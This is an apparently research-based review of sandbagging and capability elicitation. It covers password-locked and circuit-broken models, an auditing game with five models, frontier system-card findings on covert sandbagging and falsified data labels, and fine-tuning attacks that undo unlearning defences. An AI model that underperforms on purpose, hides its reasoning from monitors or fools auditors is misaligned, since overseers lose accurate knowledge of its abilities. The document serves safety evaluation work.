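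Greenblatt and colleagues saw this happen in mathematics. Pythia-1B is very bad at the MATH benchmark, so a model locked to imitate it rarely found a correct solution, and reinforcement learning recovered less of the locked capability. When they locked a model to produce words from a fixed random distribution instead of real attempts, reinforcement learning could not find good behaviour to strengthen.

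A few mediocre demonstrations can help with this problem. Models fine-tuned on a small number of answers from Pythia-7B before reinforcement learning often reached high correctness in fewer steps than models trained with reinforcement learning alone. The initial fine-tuning had to stop earlier than its test scores suggested. This makes sense if it is meant to get the model to make occasional correct attempts rather than imitate Pythia-7B well.

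### The Elicitation Game

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their locks against clever prompts. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning, and also built a tougher lock by adding circuit breaking to a password-locked model. Circuit breaking here scrambles the model's activations whenever the password is missing, so the locked and unlocked states differ inside the network as well as in the answers.

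On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the hidden answers, but steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommend it.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested the multiple-choice models from that study. It used two kinds of prompting. Prefilling starts the model's reply with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer, and five-shot prompting puts five solved questions before the real one. The table gives accuracy, and the fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs.

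| Method | Password-locked base model | Password-locked chat model | Circuit-broken base model | Circuit-broken chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five-shot prompting | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

All four are versions of Mistral. Simple prompts did much better than fine-tuning on the two ordinary locks, which seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments on other models, and if they used about as few here, we would expect fine-tuning to do poorly, based on the MMLU experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues also included a solved question in every MMLU prompt during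 locking, so their model learned to answer badly even after seeing a correct example.

No single method was best on all four models. The password-locked chat model scored 51% when the prompt included five solved questions, but only 18% after full fine-tuning, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. An evaluator who tried only full fine-tuning would have underestimated what the model could do.

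### Why steering failed, and why code was harder

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, argue that steering failed because it pushed the activations without making sure they went far enough. Their alternative sets the activations to a particular value along one direction:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t*\**v*

Here *h* is the activation at one layer and *v* is a unit vector that separates the locked state from the unlocked one. The second term removes *h*'s component along *v*, and the third replaces it with *t*\*, its average value when the password is present.

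In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly 31, and then rose steeply. Adding 40 to the locked value gives 12, which is too low to have any effect, so an experimenter who tried this might conclude that steering doesn't work.

Le and colleagues tested their method on multiple-choice questions with eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. On the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

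Steering needs an example of the model answering at full ability, which these tests got by entering the password. Without the password, Le and colleagues recovered only about 28% of the gap. Steering can therefore undo a lock, but an outside evaluator would usually have no such example to work from. Fine-tuning requires good answers to the questions, but not access to the unlocked model.

Their tests also suggest why code was harder. A multiple-choice answer is one letter, while a program is a long sequence in which every token has to fit with the ones before it. On the released circuit-broken model, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of the text was incoherent, and coherent answers recovered only 35% of the gap. Circuit breaking acts again each time the model processes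 a token, so an intervention that gets one token right may still leave the rest of a program garbled. Fine-tuning can change the weights that do the scrambling, which is probably why it did better on code.

Ordinary locks on code were easier to undo. Le and colleagues built their own locks and recovered 92% to 105% of the gap in three programming models, but only 39% in Qwen3-4B, a general model. The intervention also lowered Qwen3-4B's score with the password by 22 percentage points. They caution that their locks may have been milder than those in *The Elicitation Game*.

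Fine-tuning doesn't always succeed against circuit breaking either. When Le and colleagues built their own circuit-broken model, fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap on multiple-choice questions. The capability was still there, since accuracy with the password stayed within 4 percentage points of the original model's. Removing the adapter that held the circuit breaking turned the model back into an ordinary password-locked one. This result is hard to reconcile with the 58% that Niyigaba and colleagues got by fine-tuning a circuit-broken base model, but the two teams used different models and training. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that results depend on both how well the model is locked and how good the elicitation method is.

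### How well the results carry over to real models

An elicitation method that can't unlock a password-locked model can't be relied on to find better-hidden capabilities. Success is weaker evidence that the method would find them, because the experimenter installs the lock by narrow fine-tuning, which may make only a shallow change. A capability hidden since early in training might be harder to bring out.

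Greenblatt and colleagues tested this concern with small transformers of 18 million parameters, trained to apply a sequence of simple functions to four numbers. The weak answers were computed as if 16 of the 32 functions did nothing. Some models learned the task first and the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments, while others learned both from the start. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent. More training on the lock also made it harder to remove.

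All the models eventually unlocked, and the number of demonstrations remained small. If the same factor of up to four applied to the larger models, a task that now needs one demonstration would need at most four, which is no obstacle, while MMLU might need a thousand or more. But results from an 18-million-parameter model that manipulates digits may not carry over to a language model with hidden knowledge of pathogens.

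Another difference is that password-locked models are trained directly on good answers to the task, which keeps those answers easily accessible even when the password is missing. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a scheming model, one that deliberately underperforms to serve its own aims, might never have seen such answers. It would then have to work out good behaviour by reasoning and generalising, and fine-tuning might need more examples to bring that out. The same applies to innocent failures, where a model has an ability that its training never made prominent. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results less informative about innocent failures than about deliberate underperformance.

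The reinforcement learning results may also overstate how well the method would work on a real model. The weak models had learned to imitate strong answers, however badly, and this left some correct attempts for the reward to strengthen. A real model might never make a correct attempt.

The transfer results have a similar weakness. A password-locked model has no control over how it generalises from the demonstrations. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that a scheming model might have some control, and could improve on the subject demonstrated while still underperforming on others. They propose a harsher test in which an adversarial team periodically retrains the model during elicitation, as long as the model still does well on the examples it has already been trained on.

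Le and colleagues offer some evidence that suppression by a password lock works differently from suppression by a prompt. Within password-locked models, the direction that separates locked from unlocked hardly depended on the subject. A direction they found with school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology, which fits the transfer that Greenblatt and colleagues saw. But when a prompt told the model to answer badly, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one for a password lock, and applying it to a password-locked model recovered about 0% of the performance gap.

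They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, with no fixed password, to answer badly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 4% when such a hint was present. The direction was different again, but setting the activations along it still recovered 99% of the gap. In a variant where the model wrote its answers freely, no intervention that kept the text fluent worked on three of the four models they could test. These tests used steering rather than fine-tuning, but they show that findings from a password lock may not apply to a model that underperforms for another reason. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, gives the same caution about its own successes with fine-tuning.

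Despite these differences, Roger and Greenblatt are still fairly optimistic that elicitation will need little data even on scheming models, as long as the models resemble current transformers and good answers are prominent in them. They also note that more capable models generally learn from fewer examples, which could make future models easier to unlock than the ones in these experiments.

Their optimism does not extend to a developer who wants to deceive an auditor. The developer could train a model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, and it might look much like a password-locked model. But Roger and Greenblatt think the developer could probably rig the fine-tuning test too. The developer could add immunization, for example, which no adversary did in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments.

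## Sandbagging when the evaluator does not know what is hidden

In the password-lock experiments, the researchers knew that each model had a hidden ability, which tasks this affected and how much the password would restore. An evaluator who receives an unfamiliar model knows none of this. A low score may reflect a real limit or sandbagging, which means performing below one's actual ability on an evaluation.

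### Where sandbagging comes from

A developer may train a model to sandbag, perhaps to avoid expensive safeguards, and not tell the evaluator. Such training can make the model underperform automatically, without reasoning about it, so its written reasoning doesn't reveal the sandbagging.

A model may also sandbag strategically. It would have to recognise the test, predict that a good score would lead to something it would act to avoid, such as retraining, and answer badly on purpose. Neither developers nor evaluators would know what it was hiding. But the model may have to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to decide when and how to underperform, and a monitor might notice this.

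Underperformance can also be a by-product of training for another purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* mentions shallow unlearning and anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to give helpful answers to harmful requests. If anti-refusal training addresses only explicit refusals, the model may learn to answer poorly instead of declining. Because nobody intended these results, there may be no password or plan for an evaluator to discover.

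An evaluator with accurate training records would find any deliberate lock, unlearning or anti-refusal training, but would learn much less about a model that sandbags by its own strategy.

### Ability and tendency

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can underperform selectively. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system prompt in their experiment told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model then gave wrong answers to questions it readily answered correctly under control instructions.

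This shows that the model could sandbag when told to, but not whether a model would do so without instructions. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ask researchers to distinguish a capability, the ability to perform an act, from a propensity, the tendency to attempt it. Sandbagging by a misaligned model is most worrying when the model has both.

Another experiment they review comes closer to testing the tendency. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model did worse than without that warning and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. The researchers did not tell it to give wrong answers, but they supplied both the goal and the reason for hiding its ability.

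Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Those attempts lost credibility partly because trainers had unknowingly cued a chimpanzee called Nim to make the right signs. A prompt that gives a model a motive may act as a similar cue. The mathematics experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can connect a score with its consequences and act on the connection, but it can't show how often a model would sandbag in ordinary testing.

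### Five unfamiliar models

AISI's auditing game, run with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password. A blue team of about the same size had to determine which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model the red team had made it from. The researchers needed this limit because they could not reliably verify that a model had really lost an ability. Without the limit, the red team might have submitted a damaged model as benign when it was still hiding something.

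The red team knew how it had made each model and chose the tests. The tests covered general reasoning, programming, difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond), tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model uses software tools to find a hidden string on a computer.

The blue team had the weights, the test results and the full text of every prompt, and it could change any input. It also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a weaker reference model that it knew to be honest. It did not know how the red team had trained the models, and it could not try to identify the originals. It could not use comparisons among the five models as evidence, because an evaluator usually has only one unknown model to examine.

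In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and trained probes on the activations. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to sixteen correct demonstrations from a stronger model. The researchers did not reveal the first-phase results before the second phase began.

To classify a model correctly, the team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagging model and at most 50% to a benign one.

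| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability, first phase | Blue team's probability, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After 160 hours of work, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Cedar was sandbagging on most of the tests. Probes had indicated this, but the team did not trust them enough to use the results.

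Even the correct verdict on Oak rested partly on the wrong test. The team gave a 92% chance that Oak was sandbagging on general reasoning, where its password made no such difference, and 75% on capture-the-flag, where it did. In the second phase, training led the team to identify Cedar as sandbagging and to clear Maple, but the team also wrongly cleared Oak. Calling all five models honest would have been right for three of them but would have missed both sandbagging models.

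The blue team falsely accused Yew of sandbagging because it had expected the unknown models to be more capable than the honest reference model, and Yew was not. Yew performed like the reference model because it was essentially a copy of it. Anyone who compares a model's score with what a model of that size ought to achieve could make the same mistake.

The team made some of its errors because it lacked time. It never trained any model on a correct demonstration of capture-the-flag or tic-tac-toe, and it did not train Yew at all. The researchers think that with this training the team would probably have caught Oak and been less suspicious of Yew. They also suspect that the team exaggerated its probabilities to meet the winning thresholds, so the figures in the table are a poor guide to how sure it was.

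The result depends heavily on the red team's effort. In a trial game of 40 person-hours, where the red team made little effort, the blue team identified one of two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged none of the three benign ones. The final game therefore better represents sandbagging by a malicious developer than sandbagging that arises by accident in training. The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, which is too few to estimate how often evaluators detect sandbagging.

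### What brought the scores back

The blue team was poor at identifying sandbagging models, but its second-phase training was very good at restoring their performance. For each test, the team took one transcript of the stronger model solving a problem that the examined model had struggled with. It fine-tuned the examined model on that transcript for many passes and kept the version that improved most on the test.

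| Training | Cedar | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| One correct demonstration of the tested task | Full recovery | Full recovery, tried only after the game |
| Demonstrations of other tasks | Strong recovery, except when the demonstration was of tic-tac-toe | Almost none |
| Anti-refusal training | None | None |

A single demonstration of the tested task restored every sandbagging model's performance. Cedar always ended up scoring higher than it did with the password. Keeping the best of many versions inflates a score slightly, as it did in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, but Cedar's gains also roughly matched how much performance it had been hiding on each test.

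Anti-refusal training reduced refusals nearly to zero but did not improve any model's test scores, and most scores fell. Earlier studies had restored locked models this way, often with training questions much closer to the test. A helpful-only model, which developers use to avoid refusals, may therefore still underperform even if it answers every question.

Training on other tasks worked only when the sandbagging was broad. Training on one science demonstration raised the scores of Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, by 17 points on capture-the-flag and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. Training on a demonstration of general reasoning raised Oak's reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its capture-the-flag score.

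Oak's result is compatible with Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that demonstrations in one subject usually restored performance in the others. Their models underperformed in all of those subjects, so training on good answers in any of them counteracted the underperformance. Oak did not underperform on the reasoning test, so training on good answers there did little to change how it performed on capture-the-flag. Demonstrations of ordinary laboratory methods might likewise fail to restore the performance of a model that underperforms only on pathogens.

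The best method therefore requires a correct demonstration of the task being tested, and for open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write one. Demonstrations from another model can also disrupt a reasoning model's distinctive way of working through problems. An evaluator without suitable demonstrations might use reinforcement learning instead. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models trained to underperform resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, although supervised examples quickly restored their performance. A low score after reinforcement learning alone is thus weaker evidence of inability than a low score after training on good examples.

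### Why restoring is easier than detecting

As with unlearning, an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do needs only the higher of its scores before and after fine-tuning, but an evaluator who wants to detect sandbagging must separate the ability the model was hiding from anything the training added.

Benign models can also improve substantially with training. After training on one demonstration, Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA although it was hiding nothing, and the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. The honest reference model gained 10 points on part of the general reasoning test, and it gained just as much from a programming demonstration as from a reasoning one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is sandbagging because training on one task improves its performance on others.

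Oak shows the same problem in a model that really was sandbagging. Training on one demonstration raised its capture-the-flag score by about 35 points, while its password raised it by only 13. If the password unlocked all of Oak's hidden ability, training added the other 22 points, and an evaluator who attributed the whole gain to sandbagging would have overestimated it almost threefold. But the password may have unlocked only part of that ability, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

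No threshold on the gain avoids both false accusations and missed sandbagging. If evaluators accuse every model that gains 10 points or more, they wrongly accuse Baobab. If they raise the threshold to 15, they miss a model that hides 13 points and gains nothing else from training.

Tic-tac-toe gave the most misleading gains. One demonstration raised most models, including benign ones, to close to 100%. The opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the winning game it had just seen. The gain is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model could play before the demonstration.

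*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that, for now, developers train models on correct demonstrations of the tested task to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to detect it. This training also corrects unintentional underperformance. Detection is still useful for finding out whether models are scheming and for checking that the training has worked.

The evidence for this advice comes from two sandbagging models in the final game, both made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and from tests with clear right answers. As with other password-locked models, their hidden capabilities may also have been easier to restore than those of a model that sandbags strategically.

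### What deployed frontier models have done

The most recent evidence that models can sandbag comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both lowered their accuracy on WMDP from 84.8% to 68.9% when a prompt told them to sandbag. Corrected for guessing, the share of answers they appeared to know fell from about 80% to 59%. An evaluator would still have judged them knowledgeable, but a 16-point drop could easily put a model below a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol did not sandbag on an internal software-engineering benchmark, even when told to.

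Astra was also much better than its predecessor at sandbagging covertly on instruction. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to do this. In 2025, AISI's researchers had suggested that current models probably could not reliably sandbag undetected without special training. Astra needed only a prompt, which weakens that reassurance. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do but not whether it tends to do it.

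Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between ability and tendency in other frontier models. When the models had enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back. The main thing missing was the tendency to act on that reasoning.

The clearest shortfall in Astra's hazard scores comes from its safety training. On 60 questions about practical knowledge in biology, it scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions. The same adjustment raised its score on a virology troubleshooting test from 55.78% to 63.11%. OpenAI can make this adjustment because it can identify those answers, but it could not adjust for a deliberate error that looked like an ordinary mistake.

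There is little direct evidence that models tend to sandbag. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. This is some reassurance about the model's work inside the company, but a model could do that work well and still underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also reports that the model is among the best it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

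For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, Anthropic looked for sandbagging in the dangerous-capability tests themselves. A system card passage quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* describes a lightweight check in which another model graded 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for sandbagging or refusals. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version. According to the commentary, Anthropic thinks a model might not always mention its sandbagging in its reasoning but would be unlikely never to mention it. The commentary expresses doubt that this will remain true of more capable models.

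Finding no visible sandbagging in such a sample would show, with 95% confidence, that visible sandbagging occurs in less than about 0.3% of transcripts. It would not limit how often a model could sandbag without leaving visible signs. Cedar sandbagged this way, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts despite a long search.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested behaviour related to sandbagging. AISI found no instances of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, though it warns that models may act differently outside a simulation. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Falsifying data is a way of covertly doing a task badly, but it is different from deliberately scoring low on a capability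 test.

Apollo gives these low rates little weight, partly because it had so little time. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high setting of reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at the maximum, Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. That suspicion may have made it behave better, so the rate of 17 in 10,000 may not hold when Astra thinks it isn't being tested.

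## How much fine-tuning a test needs

Fine-tuning recovered hidden ability in most of the experiments so far, so an evaluator who distrusts a low score can fine-tune the model briefly and test it again. This can take less computation than a thorough search for prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports fine-tuning attacks that used at most 16 forward and 16 backward passes through the network. One automated search for a prompt that would work on every question took at least 5,120 forward passes.

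If fine-tuning raises the score, the training settings hardly matter, because the evaluator now knows that the model can do better than the unmodified model's score showed. If the score doesn't rise, the model may lack the knowledge, or the evaluator may have trained it badly.

### One learning rate can hide the answer

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Near a minimum of the loss, plain gradient descent along one direction leaves a share

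(1 − ηλ)ⁿ

of the original distance after *n* steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If ηλ is 0.001, 50 steps cover about 5% of the distance and 510 steps cover 40%. With ten times the learning rate, they cover 39% and more than 99%. But the evaluator can't raise η indefinitely. Above 2/λ each step overshoots by more than the last, and the direction with the sharpest curvature sets this limit for the whole model.

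Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how much this matters for unlearned models. They trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and tested them on 255 others. Each run lasted up to 510 steps, or three passes through the questions, with three random seeds at each learning rate. They stopped a run early if accuracy passed 60% or perplexity doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and a doubling meant that the training had damaged the model.

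The table gives the average number of fine-tuning steps a model took to pass 60% accuracy, or its accuracy after 510 steps if it hadn't passed 60% by then. ELM trains a model to imitate ignorance of a subject, and TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning attackers. The filtered model is one of those that O'Brien and colleagues trained without the hazardous biology.

| Model | Accuracy before | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
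|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no unlearning | 48% | 93 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| ELM | 20% | 120 steps | 33 steps | 23 steps | 20 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 56% accuracy | 40 steps | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| NPO | 28% | 51% accuracy | 66 steps | 40 steps | 46 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 31% accuracy | 126 steps | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| Filtered | 41% | – | – | 48% accuracy | 126 steps |

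At the lowest learning rate, TAR gained about 2 points in 510 steps. An evaluator who tried only that rate would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. At ten times that rate, the same model passed 60% in about 66 steps. Seven of the nine unlearned models fell short of 60% at the lowest rate, but all nine passed it at the highest rate, within 66 steps on average. None of the earlier defences that Rosati and colleagues tested held at every learning rate.

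This is good evidence of how quickly fine-tuning can raise the score, but weaker evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. The 60% target is above what Llama scored before any unlearning, so a model had to gain something from the training to reach it. Some of that gain probably came from practice with the format, because Che and colleagues measured 70% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same benchmark. The filtered model also passed 60%, although it had no hazardous knowledge to recover. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, it reached only 48% after 510 steps, while the unlearned models took between 23 and 70 steps to pass 60%. That difference suggests that the unlearned models had kept much of the material, but the filtered model is also smaller and had far less pretraining.

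Because of the stopping rule, a run that ends at 60% shows how long fine-tuning took to reach that score, but not the best score the model could reach with more fine-tuning.

### A single step, and a model that held out

Che and colleagues had already found that very little training can undo unlearning. They used eight unlearning methods to target hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each. They attacked these 64 models and one publicly released model with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, or direct changes to the weights or activations. The table gives WMDP biology accuracy for the best checkpoint from each of four methods. RR is the circuit-breaking method from earlier sections.

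| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

In one attack, Che and colleagues took a single gradient step on a batch of 64 texts, and six of the eight models gained more than 25 points. The texts came from ordinary biology papers, not the hazardous ones the models had unlearned, so they can't have taught the models much of the missing material. The researchers conclude that 16 steps are enough to undo current unlearning methods, although the settings they list also include runs of 25 and 50 steps.

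TAR seemed to be the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But the defence was not much of a success, because the model could barely write fluently. It scored 0.12 on a test of open-ended answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

Yet Rosati and colleagues pushed a TAR model past 60%, and it may have been the same one, since they used models that Che's team and others had released. A low learning rate doesn't explain the difference, because Che and colleagues used rates of at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, within or above the range where fine-tuning overcame TAR. But they trained on biology papers, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the benchmark. Overcoming TAR also took about 66 steps even at effective learning rates, more than in any of Che's runs. An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of data and train well past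 the point where most models have regained the capability.

### The other settings

Full fine-tuning works better on some models and low-rank adapters on others, so Che and colleagues took the higher of the two scores for each model. Adapters also need their own learning rates. Rosati and colleagues needed 580 steps to remove refusals from gpt-oss-20b using adapters at a rate of 10⁻⁴, but only about 193 at 10⁻³. Both rates are higher than any they tried for full fine-tuning.

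The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters in the same way. With the common optimiser AdamW and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the ELM model passed 60% in about 26 steps. With another optimiser, Muon, it was at 29% after 765 steps at the same learning rate, but reached 61% in about 316 steps at a rate five times higher.

A little fine-tuning is often enough when the model already has the ability. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits of information from one example can bring out a large part of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to 50% of a pretrained model's performance gap. These are favourable cases, though. The password-locked models needed a few hundred demonstrations on multiple-choice questions.

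Neither Che's team nor Rosati's used reinforcement learning, which is mainly useful where good demonstrations don't exist and which some models resist.

Evaluators also need to repeat runs. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) points out that identical configurations can give substantially different results. In Rosati and colleagues' figures, a model unlearned with GradDiff took 223 steps on average at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 248. Those numbers fit two runs that passed 60% in about 80 steps and one that never did. If that is what happened, someone who had run only the third seed would have thought the unlearning worked.

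This much fine-tuning is still feasible for one model and one hazard. Five learning rates with three seeds each make 15 runs, or at most 7,650 steps in total under Rosati and colleagues' limit. The toolkit from Hossain and colleagues can automate part of the search by running 50 trials on a model, using the results so far to choose the next settings. It looks for the settings that do the most harm without reducing the model's general ability too much.

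The amount of fine-tuning grows with the number of hazards, because each needs its own training. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* contrasts this with prompting a helpful-only model, which a developer can reuse for many tests. Developers may need fewer full runs if they can predict the results. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) made such predictions from features of the dataset and measurements from a short standard training run. This worked better than extrapolating from the early part of a run. They tested it on more than 1,300 runs, all with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. I expect it to do worse on an immunized model, because immunization slows learning in the early steps of training, which the short run measures.

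### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues also tampered with models to estimate the effect of prompts that a developer's testers failed to think of. Such prompts are a risk even if the developer never releases the weights. If fine-tuning raises a score at least as much as any prompt can, the fine-tuned score is a cautious estimate of what those prompts might do.

In experiments on 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of them. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that most of the research team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

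So fine-tuning gave a good upper estimate but was not the best guide to which models were more vulnerable. Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text tracked the success of prompt attacks, including the Institute's, more consistently. Adding tampering results to those of known prompt attacks modestly raised the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case vulnerability, from 0.77 to 0.83 with four predictors.

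The predictions also did not carry over well to the Institute's own test of hazardous biology, where scores correlated with WMDP scores at 0.64. After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, results from most tampering attacks on WMDP did little to predict performance on the Institute's test. All 65 models came from one original, and most were successive checkpoints from the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent cases. In a parallel experiment on refusals with only nine models, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but the evidence for a correlation was unclear.

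### Why slowing an attacker down has limits

If unlearning can't remove hazardous knowledge, a developer might try to make relearning it too slow to be worthwhile. Rosati and colleagues built such a defence, SpecDef, and then proved that an attacker can undo it.

A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. In each of five layers, SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values by a factor α, then inserts an extra layer that cancels the added stretch. The model's outputs stay the same, but the loss becomes much more sharply curved, so a learning rate that used to be safe now overshoots. With α at 10,000, every fine-tuning run on the ELM-unlearned model broke it within about 13 steps, at every learning rate tested.

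Rosati and colleagues focus on curvature after ruling out two other ways to slow training. Bad minima that could trap the model are rare and very hard to find. Moving the weights far from the attacker's goal doesn't work well because a pretrained model is already close to most things someone might fine-tune it for. They prove that only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit if the inputs are bounded and the network's other parts don't amplify signals much.

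An attacker who holds the weights can reverse this by replacing each stretched layer with *k* layers that each stretch by the *k*th root of the original amount, α. If α is 1,000,000, three layers that each stretch by 100 have the same combined effect, and the curvature falls. In a test on one defended layer of Llama with that α, adding two layers let the model relearn to 60% in 100 steps.

The attack makes the model larger in proportion to *k*, but the defender has to multiply α many times over to raise *k* by one. For a small 360-million-parameter model with every layer defended and α at 10 million, the attack made the model about ten times larger and lengthened each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The extra computation would stop a casual user but not a state.

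Rosati and colleagues extend their conclusion to any defence that works by lengthening training, which is a wider claim than their experiments cover, though Nguyen and colleagues regard the result as consistent with their own theory of immunization. An evaluator can use slow relearning to estimate how much training an attacker would need, but not to measure what the model knows.

### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

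Fine-tuning has also served as a way to forecast models that nobody has trained yet. Some abilities stay near guessing in small models and begin to rise only past a certain scale, which researchers call emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on a task makes the rise begin in weaker models, and that more data moves it further. They wrote the score as

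score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

Here *L* is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as models improve, and *E* is the loss at which the ability emerges. *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the slope. They then let *E* depend on the number of fine-tuning examples *D*:

*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

The constants *k*, α and *C* come from fitting the results. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and, with prompting alone, the ability emerges at a loss *E* of 1.8. The model scores at chance because its loss is still too high. If fine-tuning raises *E* to 2.2, the same model does better than chance, and the experimenter can measure how *E* shifts as the amount of fine-tuning data shrinks. The experimenter can then extrapolate down to the handful of examples in a prompt to predict when a future model will show the ability without fine-tuning.

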